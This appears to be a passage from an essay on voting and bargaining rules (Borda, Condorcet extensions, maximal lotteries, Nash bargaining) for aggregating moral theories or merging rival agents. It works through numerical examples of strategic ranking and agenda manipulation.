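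For One, Two and Three, the weights replace the credences. M scores 45 × 2 + 35 × 2 + 20 × 2 = 200, Q scores 170, P 135 and R 95, so the rule chooses M. Apart from a factor of 100, these are the totals that the evenly spaced labels 3, 2, 1 and 0 gave at the outset. The rankings gave no reason to prefer those labels to 10, 2, 1 and 0, but MacAskill and colleagues argue for even spacing.

### The argument for even spacing

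MacAskill and colleagues start their argument from a condition they call Updating Consistency. Suppose A is more appropriate than B, and one then becomes more confident in a theory that ranks A above B, lowering one's other credences in proportion. A must then remain more appropriate than B. Otherwise, new evidence for a theory could make the decision worse by that theory's own standard, which would be perverse. Voting rules that always elect the option that beats every other head to head, when there is one, violate this condition, so MacAskill and colleagues reject them.

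Scoring rules satisfy it. A scoring rule gives each option a number of points that depends only on its place in a ranking, and chooses the option with the highest credence-weighted total. Suppose A leads B by *d* points, and an agent moves a fraction *λ* of her credence in every theory to a theory T that ranks A above B. A's new lead is (1 − *λ*) × *d* plus *λ* times A's lead over B under T. The first part is positive and the second cannot be negative, so A stays ahead. MacAskill and colleagues report that among the commonly discussed and plausible voting systems, only scoring rules have this property.

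The shift in credence has to be the same for every option. *Accounting for Context* (2026) considers credences that depend on the context of a decision. It identifies a class of decision rules that may fail to prefer an option that every theory ranks higher if the context can change credences without limit. With fixed credences, the Borda rule always prefers such an option, because the option gets more points from every theory.

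My Favourite Option is one of many scoring rules, and gives one point for first place and none for the rest. Requiring each place to earn more than the next excludes it, but still allows unevenly spaced scores such as 10, 2, 1 and 0. To single out the Borda rule's even spacing, MacAskill and colleagues add a condition called Cancellation, which says that if, for every pair of options, one thinks each is equally likely to be the better one, then all the options are equally appropriate. H. P. Young proved in 1974 that the Borda rule is the only scoring rule that satisfies the equivalent condition for voters.

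An example with three options shows why Cancellation requires evenly spaced points. Suppose someone has 50 per cent credence in a theory that ranks A above B above C, and 50 per cent in a theory with the opposite ranking. Every pair is evenly balanced, so Cancellation requires a three-way tie. A and C each have one first place and one last place, and B has two second places. They tie only if the points for second place are halfway between those for first and last.

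B might seem better than a tie suggests, since it avoids the worst result on either theory. MacAskill and colleagues regard preferring B for this reason as an ordinal equivalent of risk aversion. When theories have comparable numbers, they endorse risk-neutrality as the default, so that only expected choiceworthiness matters. They see no reason to be less risk-neutral about ranks.

This inference is doubtful, as a case from MacAskill's doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), helps to show. A doctor, Susan, has a patient with either condition X or condition Y, and she thinks the two are equally likely. Drug A cures X completely but kills a patient with Y, and drug C does the reverse. Drug B almost completely cures either. MacAskill gives a complete cure a value of 100, an almost complete one 99 and death 0. A risk-neutral doctor would choose B, which has an expected value of 99, compared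 with 50 for A or C. If we keep only the order of the outcomes, we have the two opposite rankings again, and the Borda rule gives a tie. It would also give a tie if B were worth 1 instead of 99, although B would then be a terrible choice. Risk neutrality therefore leads to a tie only if we also assume that the value of the middle option is exactly halfway between those of the other two, which we can't learn from a ranking.

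Tarsney, who objects in general to turning ranks into scores, concludes that the Borda rule does not fully address the problem that ordinal theories pose. The economist Klaus Nehring has a similar worry. In his lecture slides *Impartial Ordinalism* (2023), he compares using evenly spaced scores to assigning equal probabilities to possibilities one knows nothing about. He suggests that in both cases ignorance may rule out an expected-value calculation. He adds that without cardinal information there is no basis for defining risk aversion. If so, there is no basis for defining risk neutrality either.

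Defenders of the rule can reply that one can calculate the same totals without giving points for places, by holding a weighted vote between every pair of options and adding up the margins by which each option wins or loses. The table shows these margins, with their sums in the last column.

| | Against P | Against M | Against Q | Against R | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | | −10 | −10 | −10 | −30 |
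| M | 10 | | 30 | 60 | 100 |
| Q | 10 | −30 | | 60 | 40 |
| R | 10 | −60 | −60 | | −110 |

Subtracting the number of options ranked above each option from the number ranked below it gives these same totals. The margins depend only on who prefers what and on the weights, so they require no assumptions about strength of preference. MacAskill and colleagues use a similar example from tennis. One player beats everybody, but always in a final-set tiebreak, and another loses narrowly to the first and beats everyone else in straight sets. Majority methods favour the first player and the Borda rule favours the second. MacAskill and colleagues admit that it is not obvious which is right.

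The reply shows that the numbers can come from the weights, which are cardinal anyway. But the rule still counts every opponent equally, so the result depends on which options are in the tournament.

### Copies and inferior options

Suppose One proposes two copies of P, each slightly worse than the original, so that all three agents rank them directly below P. Nobody would choose a copy when P is available, yet adding them makes P win by 335 to 310. Each copy gives P one point from every ballot, 100 in all. M gains only 55 points per copy, from Two and Three, who rank M above P and therefore above the copies. M's margin over P, originally 65, falls by 45 with each copy.

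Two and Three can do the same for their favourites.

| Copied option | Inferior copies needed | Score of the copied option | Score of M |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2 | 335 | 310 |
| Q | 1 | 270 | 265 |
| R | 6 | 695 | 680 |

If each agent adds one inferior copy of its own favourite, Q wins 405 to 400. The result then depends on when the agents stop proposing options, and none has a reason to stop first.

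This is a general defect. Nehring (2018) points out in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice* that any option can become the Borda winner in this way, provided that no other option is better for everyone. In an extreme example from the 2023 slides, 99 per cent of voters rank *a* first, *b* second, and a hundred other options below them. The remaining 1 per cent rank *b* first, then the same hundred options, and *a* last. With 100 voters, the Borda rule selects *b* by 10,001 points to 9,999, although 99 per cent of the voters prefer *a* and every voter ranks *b* above all the hundred other options.

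A morally uncertain person has no reason to invent bad options, but she can run into the same problem by accident. MacAskill and colleagues discuss an example that they credit to the philosopher Graham Oddie. Sophie can let a runaway train kill five people, flick a switch so that it kills one person on another track, or push a large man in front of it. She has 40 per cent credence in utilitarianism, which ranks the switch first, pushing second and doing nothing last. She splits the other 60 per cent equally between two Kantian theories that rank doing nothing first, one of which ranks the switch above pushing while the other ranks them equal. With the subtraction for ties, the switch scores 50, doing nothing 40 and pushing −90. Now suppose Sophie notices that she can flick the switch to the left or to the right, with the same effect. Each way of flicking it still scores 50, but doing nothing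 rises to 60 and wins.

Voting theorists call two options like these clones, because everyone ranks them next to each other. MacAskill and colleagues respond by giving every option a size, which they call a measure, so that all the sizes add up to one. An option's score is then the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it. If flicking the switch has a size of a third, flicking it left and flicking it right get a sixth each. Flicking the switch then scores 16⅔, doing nothing 13⅓ and pushing −30, whether or not one distinguishes left from right. With a measure, the rule can also cover infinitely many options, such as every division of a sum of money, because their sizes can still add up to one.

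This works for Sophie because all three theories rank the two ways of flicking the switch as equal. It works less well for copies that are slightly worse than the original. If P, M, Q and R get a quarter each, and any copies share the original's quarter equally, then with the subtraction M has a total of 25 votes. P's total is about 9 with two copies and stays below 17.5 however many One adds. But two inferior copies raise Q's total to about 26.7, so Two still gets the result it wants. Two needs one copy without the measure and two with it. Inferior copies help because each ranks below the original on every ballot, so part of Q's own quarter now counts in Q's favour.

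Tarsney doubts that such a measure can be defined in a natural way without making the result depend on irrelevant facts about the situation. For example, if Sophie could push the man from either of two bridges, it is unclear whether pushing should then count as a larger option than flicking the switch. A person can settle such questions for herself, but rival agents would have to agree on the sizes, which affect who wins. One agent would say that the copies of P are separate options that each deserve a full share, and with equal shares it wins again by 335 to 310.

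An extra option can also turn a victory for the stronger party into a compromise. Suppose an agent with 55 votes ranks X above Y above Z, and an agent with 45 votes has the opposite ranking. X scores 110, Y 100 and Z 90, so the stronger agent gets its favourite. When two agents have opposite rankings, each step down the stronger agent's ranking lowers an option's score by that agent's votes and raises it by the other's, so the stronger agent's favourite always wins, however many options lie between the two favourites.

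If we add an option D that both agents rank directly below Y, the stronger agent ranks X, Y, D, Z, and the weaker one ranks Z, Y, D, X. Y scores 200 and X 165, so the compromise, Y, wins. Neither agent would pick D over Y, and adding D gives no new information about how they compare X, Y and Z. If both agents had ranked D last instead, X would have won by 210 to 200. Weighting the options by a measure does not fix this. If Y splits its third of the measure evenly with D, Y still wins, by about 16.7 to 6.7.

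Nehring's 2018 paper proposes to repair the rule by weighting each opponent by the share of voters who rank it first. An option's score is then the weighted sum of its margins. He calls this the plurality-weighted Borda rule. An inferior copy is nobody's first choice, so it has no weight, and adding it changes neither the other options' scores nor the winner. Among One, Two and Three, the opponents P, Q and R have weights of 45, 35 and 20 per cent, and M has none. M's score is 0.45 × 10 + 0.35 × 30 + 0.20 × 60 = 27. Q scores 16.5, P −5.5 and R −16.5, so M wins.

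For rival agents, the weights are also the odds of winning the fight. M's score of 27 is therefore the average margin by which M would beat the outcome of the fight in a vote. This links the rule to the no-deal outcome, but it does not show that any particular agent would prefer M to the gamble. The rule also does not help the weaker of two opposed agents. In the case of X, Y and Z, X wins with or without D, so the outcome is stable and the stronger agent always gets its favourite.

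Nehring does not claim that these weights are ideal. He also warns that the clear meaning of first places in a ranking does not by itself justify giving them a special role. He sets strategic behaviour aside because he is asking which option is best given the voters' true preferences.

### Rankings with gaps

The Borda rule needs complete rankings, but an agent may be unable to compare some outcomes. Elkin argued in 2024 that an extension of the rule to incomplete rankings fails, and recommended approval voting instead.

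The most obvious extension keeps the definition and leaves out comparisons that a theory does not make. Suppose one is certain of a theory that ranks A above B but cannot compare C with either. A has one option below it and scores 1, B has one above it and scores −1, and C scores 0. The rule therefore makes A more appropriate than C and C more appropriate than B, although the theory supports neither claim. If the theory also ranked ten more options between A and B, all incomparable with C, A's lead over C would grow from 1 to 11, even though the theory would still not compare the two.

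Gaps in a ranking also affect how much influence each voter has. In a four-way choice, an agent with a full ranking can give an option up to three points, while an agent that compares only P and R can give one. *Voting with Incomplete Preferences* (Endriss 2019) presents a model, developed with Zoi Terzopoulou, in which a voter's impact depends on how many comparisons the voter supplies. Either way of setting that impact has a drawback when voters are rivals. If each comparison counts the same, an agent that truly cannot compare some outcomes loses power. If each agent has the same total influence, an agent can concentrate its influence by pretending it can compare only the two options it cares about most.

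Elections with ranked ballots face a simpler version of the problem, because many voters rank only a few candidates. Fox and Bruyns (2025), in *An Evaluation of Borda Count Variations Using Ranked Choice Voting Data*, compared versions of the rule that count such ballots differently. The choice of version can decide the winner. Suppose Two lists only Q. If unlisted options get no points, Q wins with 170, ahead of P with 135 and M with 130. If unlisted options share the remaining points equally, P and Q tie at 170 and M has 165. Listing only Q therefore gets Two its favourite under the first version but risks P, its worst outcome, under the second.

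Approval voting avoids many of these difficulties. A theory can approve two options that it cannot compare. A voter's approval of M also does not depend on how many other options there are, so adding an inferior copy of P does not reduce M's votes. But a ranking does not show which options a theory approves, and the winner can depend on where we draw the line. If One, Two and Three approve only their favourites, P wins with 45 votes, but if each approves its top two, M wins with all 100.

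Moral theories often supply the line themselves by classing some options as permissible and others as wrong. Rival agents could use the no-deal outcome as the line and approve every option they prefer to a fight. M then wins unanimously if all three prefer it to the gamble, the same comparison that Heitzig and Simmons's consensus rule requires. The method is also fairly resistant to strategic voting in our example. One cannot get P by withdrawing its approval of M, because M would still have 55 votes to P's 45, and neither Two nor Three can gain this way either. If One had 51 votes, though, it could get P by withdrawing its approval of M.

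The drawback is that an agent can no longer express a preference between two options that it approves. *Combining the Borda Count with Approval and Disapproval Voting* quotes the objection of Balinski and Laraki (2022) that voters need at least three grades to express their opinions. This objection is weaker for an agent with large gaps in its ranking, because it has fewer preferences to express.

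### False rankings

The Borda rule chooses M if all three agents report their rankings honestly. But Two can get Q by claiming to rank Q first, R second, M third and P last. Two moves R up only to push M down. This lowers M's score from 200 to 165, while Q stays at 170 and wins.

One can prevent this if it expects it. The obvious response is to keep P first and M second and move Q from third place to last. Q then drops to 125, but R gains a place on both ballots and wins with 175, which is One's worst outcome. One's best response is to rank M first, above its real favourite, P. M then scores 210 against Two's false ballot and wins. Two cannot prevent this, because even if it ranked M last, M would have 175 points and Q could have no more than 170. So the rule may still produce M, but only because One has correctly guessed what Two will do and has also submitted a false ranking.

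Some theorists favour majority methods because they are hard to manipulate through strategic voting. MacAskill and colleagues think this advantage should not matter to a morally uncertain person, who has "no need to worry about theories 'lying'". She knows which theories she has credence in and how they rank the options, so a theory's stated ranking cannot differ from its true one.

Rival agents fill in their own ballots, and Two gains by filling in a false one. The others may be able to detect this because a false ranking, unlike an invented utility number, contradicts the agent's real preferences. If One has seen Two choose M over R, it has evidence against Two's ballot. But the outcomes of a value handshake are mostly unlike anything the agents have chosen between before, so there may be no such evidence. The agents also decide which options to propose. A morally uncertain person can take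 her options as given and worry only about how to count them, but One can invent copies of P just to win.

Nehring's version fixes the problem with copies but not with false rankings. If Two submits the same false ranking, a majority of 55 votes seems to prefer R to M, and M's score falls from 27 to 13. Q's score stays at 16.5, so Q wins.

Other ranked voting rules have the same weakness. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved a theorem about rules that involve no chance and select exactly one option for every possible combination of complete rankings. If at least three options can win under such a rule, and no voter can ever gain by submitting a false ranking, then one voter is a dictator, meaning the rule always selects that voter's favourite among the options that can win. Giving voters unequal weights does not help, because the theorem also covers rules that treat voters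 unequally. This version of the theorem does not cover approval ballots, because they are not rankings, but an agent still has to decide how far down its ranking to approve options, and the best choice may depend on what the others do.

The theorem does not imply that lying is easy or that every voter can profit from it. Among One, Two and Three, only Two can gain by lying when the other two report their honest rankings. One cannot make P win, because no ranking with P at the top keeps M, Q and R all below P's 135 points. Three cannot make R win. Even Two has to know the others' weights and rankings to tell that its lie will work.

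A dictatorship gives agents no reason to lie, and My Favourite Theory is a dictatorship for a morally uncertain person. But if One were the dictator, the result would be P, and Two and Three would rather fight. Using chance can also remove the incentive to lie, within the limits set by Gibbard's later theorem. A third way is to allow only two results, for instance M or the fight, and hold a vote between them. Each agent then does best to vote for the result it prefers. But someone has to choose which option to put up against the fight, and Two would want Q rather than M.

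## Pairwise majority rules and maximal lotteries

Pairwise majority voting holds a weighted vote between every two options, so nobody has to choose a single option to put to a vote against fighting. An option that beats every other option is a Condorcet winner. A rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists is a Condorcet extension, and MacAskill and colleagues describe these rules as the gold standard within voting theory.

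M is the Condorcet winner among P, M, Q and R. Each agent ranks only its own favourite above M, so M wins every pairwise contest unless one agent holds at least half the votes. One, Two and Three therefore only have to agree that none of them has half. They can leave their exact weights unsettled, which helps because rivals who disagree about their chances in a war would find it hard to agree on them. If One had 51 votes, P would be the Condorcet winner, but the Borda rule would still choose M, with 200 points to P's 153. This gives a strong agent a reason to prefer pairwise voting and its weaker rivals a reason to prefer the Borda rule.

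Adding inferior copies of P, which made P the Borda winner, does not change the result under pairwise majority rule. M beats each copy by 55 to 45, and its other contests stay as they were. A new option can stop M from winning only if M fails to beat it. In the runaway train case, Sophie does not need to assign sizes to her options. Doing nothing beats both flicking the switch and pushing by 60 to 40, whether or not she treats flicking the switch left and flicking it right as separate options.

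False rankings are also less effective in pairwise voting than under the Borda rule, where Two could get Q by pretending to dislike M. Two cannot make Q beat M in a pairwise vote, because One and Three prefer M and hold 65 votes. It can only make M lose to P or R, both of which it ranks below M. Then either P or R becomes the Condorcet winner, or there is no Condorcet winner.

### Cycles and Arrow's theorem

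A vote can also lack a Condorcet winner when everyone votes honestly. In Hiring Decision, an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Jason must choose one of three job applicants. A is a single mother with no other options for work, B is a recent graduate with a strong CV from a privileged background, and C is a young black man from a poor background who has other offers. Jason divides his credence among three views.

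| View | Credence (%) | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|
| Virtue theory, which favours compassion | 30 | A, B, C |
| Non-consequentialism, which favours qualifications | 30 | B, C, A |
| Consequentialism, which favours benefit to society | 40 | C, A, B |

A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 60 to 40, and C beats A by 70 to 30. Each view ranks the applicants consistently, but the majorities form a cycle. Whichever applicant Jason hires, he thinks another applicant would probably have been better.

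Kenneth Arrow proved that a voting rule can avoid cycles only by giving up something else. Suppose a rule turns any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking without cycles. Suppose also that it ranks A above B whenever every voter prefers A to B, and that its order of A and B depends only on how each voter ranks those two. Then some voter is a dictator, whose preferences the collective ranking always follows.

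Of the rules so far, My Favourite Theory has a dictator. Pairwise majority voting satisfies both conditions but can produce cycles. The Borda rule violates the second condition, which is why copies of P could change the order of P and M. The theorem does not apply to random dictatorship, which produces a lottery instead of a ranking, or to approval voting, which starts from approvals instead of rankings.

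Eric Maskin's weaker version of the second condition lets the collective order of two options depend on how many other options each voter ranks between them. The Borda rule satisfies this version. *Good election rules with more than three candidates are Borda* (2024) shows that with four or more options, the Borda rules are the only good rules that do, though with three options there are others that differ greatly from Borda. This gives the Borda rule's defenders another argument, but only if they can explain why the number of options in between should matter, given that agents who can invent options can change it.

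### Smallest defeats and uncovered options

The Simpson–Kramer method resolves a cycle by choosing the option whose worst defeat is smallest. In Hiring Decision, A loses to C by 40 points and B loses to A by 40, but C loses to B by only 20, so Jason should hire C. The Borda rule also selects C, with 110 points to A's 100 and B's 90. MacAskill and colleagues find this intuitively right, because the three rankings are rotations of one another and the ranking with the highest credence should prevail.

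The method violates Arrow's independence condition, because an option's worst defeat can be against a third option. It also violates his unanimity condition lower down its ranking, because it ties any two options that each lose some contest unanimously, even if everyone prefers one to the other.

The method compares only the options' worst defeats, so it can favour an option that loses every contest. Suppose Two submits the false ranking Q, R, M, P, which got it Q under the Borda rule. M now loses to R by 10 points. P loses to M, Q and R, but only by 10 each time, so it ties with M for first place. Two has risked its worst outcome without gaining anything. No other false ranking would help Two either. One's 45 votes ensure that P never loses by more than 10, and Q always loses to M by 30, so Q cannot have the smallest worst defeat. MacAskill and colleagues think that two more complicated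 Condorcet extensions, the Schulze method and ranked pairs, are better than Simpson–Kramer, but they use Simpson–Kramer because it is simpler and all three fail in the same way under moral uncertainty.

Tarsney recommends the uncovered set instead. If there are no tied contests, one option covers another when it beats that option and everything that option beats. The uncovered set contains the options that nothing covers. M covers P, Q and R, so it is the only member. In Hiring Decision, A beats B and B beats C, but A does not beat C, so A does not cover B. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs, so all three applicants are uncovered and Jason may hire any of them.

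This rule avoids Tarsney's complaint against the Borda rule, because it does not turn ranks into scores. It also uses very little information, since a victory by 51 to 49 counts as much as one by 99 to 1. If the rule makes several options appropriate, a morally uncertain person can pick any of them, but rival agents who disagree about A, B and C will also disagree about which one to choose, so they would need a second rule.

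### A lottery that no option beats

In 1984 Peter Fishburn proposed choosing from a cycle by a maximal lottery, with chances calculated from the margins. Suppose we draw one option from a lottery, one from another lottery, and then a voter by weight. The first lottery is maximal if, compared with every other lottery, the voter is at least as likely to prefer the first option as the second.

Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer, in *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation*, describe this as a game between two players. Each secretly picks an option, and the player whose option loses the vote pays the other the margin. In Hiring Decision, a player who always picks C loses to one who picks B, so a good player has to randomize, as in rock-paper-scissors. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that some random mixture of options never loses on average, and in voting this mixture is almost always unique.

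Let *a*, *b* and *c* be the chances of A, B and C. Against A, the lottery loses 40 points when it draws B and gains 40 when it draws C, so it breaks even if *b* = *c*. Against B, it gains 40 when it draws A and loses 20 when it draws C, so it breaks even if *a* is half of *c*. This gives A 20 per cent, B 40 per cent and C 40 per cent. The table shows a check of this result.

| Opponent | From drawing A (20%) | From drawing B (40%) | From drawing C (40%) | Average margin |
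|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −16 | +16 | 0 |
| B | +8 | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| C | −8 | +8 | 0 | 0 |

In a cycle of three, each option's chance of winning is proportional to the margin between the other two. The results can look odd, because B is as likely to win as C despite having the lowest Borda score and one of the two worst defeats. But a lottery that moved some of B's share to A would lose to C.

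When there is a Condorcet winner, the maximal lottery always selects it, so One, Two and Three would get M. But Two can create a cycle by claiming to rank P second. Its ballot then reads Q, P, M, R, and P beats M by 60 points, M beats Q by 30 and Q beats P by 10. The lottery now gives Q a 60 per cent chance, P 30 per cent and M 10 per cent. Two prefers this to getting M for certain if its utility for M is below two thirds, on a scale where its favourite is worth 1 and its last choice 0. The fight was worth 0.39 to Two, so if its utility for M is between 0.39 and two thirds, Two would accept M rather than fight but would still gain by lying.

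Two has to take a risk to do this. Any option that it truly prefers to M would still lose to M, because Two's honest ballot already favours that option and its lie cannot change the other ballots. A lottery over M and such options would also lose to M, so it could not be maximal. A false ranking can therefore only produce a lottery with some chance of an option that Two ranks below M. An agent that knows only its ranking could not tell whether it prefers such a lottery to M.

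### Lotteries as candidates

Because a maximal lottery depends only on rankings, it selects M even if all three agents would rather have the gamble between their favourites. For example, if each agent values M at only 0.25, the gamble is worth more to all of them (0.52, 0.39 and 0.27), but M still beats P, Q and R one at a time.

The mathematician Scott Garrabrant proposed fixing this by making lotteries themselves the candidates. Agents vote between two lotteries according to expected utility, and the goal is to find a maximal lottery over lotteries. One draws a lottery from it and then an outcome from that lottery. The rule needs each agent's cardinal utilities but does not compare them between agents, since each agent only reports which of two lotteries it prefers.

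If all three agents value M at 0.9, M still wins outright. Any two agents form a majority, so to beat M a lottery would have to be worth more than 0.9 to each of two agents, and therefore more than 1.8 to the two together. If each agent values its third choice at 0.2, no mixture of P, Q and R is worth more than 1.2 to any two agents together, and adding some chance of M to the mixture cannot raise that total above 1.8.

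If all three agents value M at 0.25, they all prefer the gamble to M, but the gamble does not win either. An even lottery between P and Q is worth 0.6 to One and 0.5 to Two, so both prefer it to the gamble. Two and Three prefer an even lottery between Q and R, worth 0.6 to each, to the one between P and Q. One and Three prefer a lottery with a 35 per cent chance of P and a 65 per cent chance of R to the one between Q and R, but One and Two prefer the even lottery between P and Q to this one. So the lotteries also form a cycle, in which two agents can always combine against the third, and the rule has to randomise among the lotteries.

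It is unclear whether a maximal lottery over lotteries always exists. In *Open Problem in Voting Theory*, Garrabrant proves that one exists if there are only finitely many lotteries to choose from. With infinitely many, the corresponding game may have no solution, just as there is no best strategy when two players each name a number and the larger number wins. Garrabrant and Sam Eisenstat looked for an applicable proof in work on auctions, which raise similar problems, but found none. A proof proposed in the comments has a doubtful last step. *(Geometrically) Maximal Lottery-Lotteries Exist* offers an existence proof for a modified definition.

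The gap matters little in practice, because agents could restrict themselves to chances that are multiples of some small fraction. Garrabrant tried this for three candidates and three voters with two different fractions, and the candidates' chances of winning were almost the same, at 26.2, 41.5 and 32.3 per cent with one fraction and 26.3, 41.7 and 32.0 per cent with the other. A bigger obstacle is that ordinal agents would have to compare a great many lotteries. Under Heitzig and Simmons's consensus rule, they compare M with only one.

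### Losing by gaining support

MacAskill and colleagues reject all Condorcet extensions for violating Updating Consistency, since under these rules a theory can get a worse result when it gains support. In their example, Tactical Decisions, a military commander named Jane has to take aid through enemy territory and has four options.

- **A:** bomb a hospital to distract the enemy, which kills ten civilians but spares all the soldiers on both sides.
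- **B:** bomb an ammunition factory, which kills ten engineers and leaves 90 of the 100 soldiers on each side alive.
- **C:** go in moderately armed, after which 75 soldiers on each side survive.
- **D:** go in heavily armed, after which 95 of her soldiers and none of the enemy's survive.

Jane has some credence in five theories. She then hears new arguments for the fifth, which forbids killing civilians or engineers as a means to an end. Her credence in it rises from one sixteenth to a quarter, while the ratios between her credences in the other four stay the same.

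| Theory | Ranking, best first | Credence before (sixteenths) | Credence after (twentieths) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | A, B, C, D | 5 | 5 |
| Partialist consequentialism | D, A, B, C | 3 | 3 |
| Mild non-consequentialism | D, A, C, B | 3 | 3 |
| Moderate non-consequentialism | B, C, D, A | 4 | 4 |
| Thoroughgoing non-consequentialism | C, D, B, A | 1 | 5 |

Before the change, the worst defeats of A, B, C and D are by 6/16, 6/16, 8/16 and 4/16, so Simpson–Kramer chooses D. Afterwards they are by 10/20, 2/20, 4/20 and 8/20, so it chooses B. The fifth theory ranks D above B, so Jane's decision has become worse by the standard of the theory she now finds more convincing. The Schulze method and ranked pairs make the same switch. The Borda rule moves from A to D, which the fifth theory ranks higher.

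Voting theorists call the corresponding problem in elections the no-show paradox, because some voters would have got a result they preferred by staying at home. Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that, with four or more options, every Condorcet extension that does not use chance can produce this paradox.

Moulin's theorem doesn't apply to maximal lotteries because they use chance. Before the change, the lottery gives A a 1/7 chance and B and D 3/7 each. Afterwards, it gives B 4/7, D 2/7 and C 1/7. For the fifth theory, the new lottery stochastically dominates the old one, since it moves some of D's chance to C, which the theory prefers, and removes the chance of A, which the theory ranks last.

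Brandl and colleagues prove that, under maximal lotteries, a group of voters can never stay away and thereby give every member a lottery that stochastically dominates the one they would get by voting. Their proof compares the old lottery, chosen without the group, with the new one, chosen after the group joins. The whole electorate does not on balance prefer the old lottery, because the new one is maximal for it. The original voters do not on balance prefer the new lottery, because the old one is maximal for them. The newcomers' margin is the difference between the margins of these two electorates, so the newcomers cannot on balance prefer the old lottery, as they would if it stochastically dominated the new one for every member.

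The result does not rule out that a voter with cardinal utilities does better by abstaining. In an example from Brandl and colleagues, three voters have the rankings *a, b, c*, then *b, c, a*, then *c, a, b*. If all three vote, each option wins with probability one third. If the first voter abstains, *b* and *c* tie, and any lottery between them is maximal. If the rule breaks the tie in favour of *b*, the first voter does better by abstaining whenever they value *b* closer to *a* than to *c*.

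The uncovered set also does well in Tactical Decisions. It contains A, B and D at first, and A, C and D afterwards, so C, the fifth theory's favourite, has replaced B, its third choice. Tarsney argues that the objection has little force against his rule.

Rival agents have less reason to worry about the paradox. New evidence for a theory should bring a decision closer to what is right, but an agent's greater weight is not evidence that its aims are correct. Still, under Simpson–Kramer, an agent in the position of the fifth theory would rather have one vote in sixteen than five in twenty. It might therefore argue for a smaller weight, or hide its growing power if the agreement adjusted weights as power changed. If the agents fix the weights when they merge and count every vote, they cannot exploit the paradox afterwards, though they can still submit false rankings.

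### Two agents

Majority voting produces no compromise between two agents, because the heavier one wins every contest on which they disagree. Its favourite is therefore always the Condorcet winner, which Simpson–Kramer, the uncovered set and the maximal lottery all select. In the earlier case of X, Y and Z, adding an option just below the compromise, Y, made Y the Borda winner, but under these rules the agent with 55 votes still gets X. Garrabrant's rule also selects X, because 55 votes prefer X for certain to every other lottery. Under these rules, Scott Alexander's paperclip AI, which has a 60 per cent chance of victory, would turn the whole universe into paperclips.

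For the weaker agent, X is the worst outcome, so a fight with any chance of victory stochastically dominates the agreement. Garrabrant suggests that maximal lotteries are the better substitute for war if the side with more resources would certainly win, and that drawing a random ballot is better if each side's chance of winning is proportional to its resources. One, Two and Three are in the second situation.

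One could repair the majority rules by admitting only lotteries that every agent likes at least as much as the random ballot, but the stronger agent would still decide which of these wins. Suppose both agents value Y at 0.6. The random ballot is worth 0.55 to the stronger agent and 0.45 to the weaker, so both prefer Y. But the stronger agent does best with a lottery that gives Y a 75 per cent chance and X a 25 per cent chance. This lottery is worth 0.70 to the stronger agent and 0.45 to the weaker, so the weaker agent would gain nothing over the random ballot.

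## Nash bargaining between moral theories

In that last case, both agents could gain by choosing Y over a random ballot, and the repaired majority rule gives the whole gain to the stronger one. Bargaining theory is about how to divide such a gain. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the option that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the no-deal outcome, which is what each party gets if they fail to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, apply this idea to moral theories. They treat each theory as a bargainer and use the person's credence in it as an exponent:

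*N*(*x*) = Πᵢ (*u*ᵢ(*x*) − *u*ᵢ(*d*))^*w*ᵢ

Here *u*ᵢ(*x*) is the utility of *x* to party *i*, *d* is the no-deal outcome and *w*ᵢ is the party's weight. Π denotes the product over all parties. The solution is the option or lottery with the largest *N* among those that no party likes less than *d*.

In the case of X, Y and Z, the Nash bargaining solution gives Y a 92 per cent chance and X an 8 per cent chance. Compared with the random ballot, the stronger agent gains 0.08 and the weaker agent gains 0.10. Under the majority rule, the stronger agent gains 0.15 and the weaker agent gains nothing.

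### Why a product

Nash showed that his solution is the only one that satisfies four axioms. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, state them roughly as follows:

- **Scale invariance:** changing the zero or the unit of a party's utility does not change the solution.
- **Pareto optimality:** no other feasible option is better for one party and worse for none.
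- **Symmetry:** parties with the same utilities and the same no-deal utility do equally well.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing an option that was not the solution does not change the solution.

The version with exponents drops the symmetry axiom, because a theory with 90 per cent credence should count for more than one with 10 per cent. The fourth axiom is the most disputed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite the objection that if a party's best possible result gets worse, the party may lower its aspirations and settle for less, even if nobody was going to choose that result.

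The other argument for the product comes from a model of haggling. Two parties take turns making offers, and after each rejection there is a small chance *q* that the talks collapse with no deal. A party accepts an offer if it is at least as good as rejecting it and making its own offer. Suppose the first party's offer would give it a gain of *a* over no deal, and the second party's offer would give the second a gain of *b*. Each offers the other just enough to accept, so the first party's offer yields gains of *a* and (1 − *q*)*b*, and the second's yields (1 − *q*)*a* and *b*. The product of the gains is the same for both offers. As *q* shrinks, the two offers converge from opposite sides on the agreement where the product is largest.

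Unequal exponents can arise in this game if one party replies faster than the other, because negotiations then have less time to collapse after that party rejects an offer. Credence has no obvious connection with speed of reply. Harry Lloyd, who defends a different bargaining model in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, calls the exponents undermotivated. Kaczmarek and colleagues leave them out, so credence counts only through the no-deal outcome. The game describes rival agents better than it describes moral theories, but the agents' power already affects their odds in a fight, so also using it as an exponent counts it twice.

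### Cardinal but not comparable utilities

If we multiply all of One's utilities by 100, One's gain from every option becomes 100 times as large. This multiplies *N* by 100^0.45, or about 7.9, for every option, so the best option stays the same. Adding a constant to One's utilities doesn't change the best option either, because the constant cancels when we subtract the no-deal utility. Unlike a weighted sum, the Nash solution therefore needs no common unit, and a theory does not gain influence just because its stakes are astronomical.

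The Nash bargaining solution needs cardinal utilities because it depends on proportions between gains, which a ranking does not contain. Kaczmarek and colleagues compare an option that gives two parties gains of 4 and 4 with one that gives them 2 and 6. The products are 16 and 12, so the solution selects the first option, and they say that it favours equal division. But saying that two parties' gains are equal is meaningless without a common unit. The product compares proportional changes. Moving from the second option to the first doubles one party's gain and cuts the other's by a third, whatever units they use.

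### Eating meat, killing and donating

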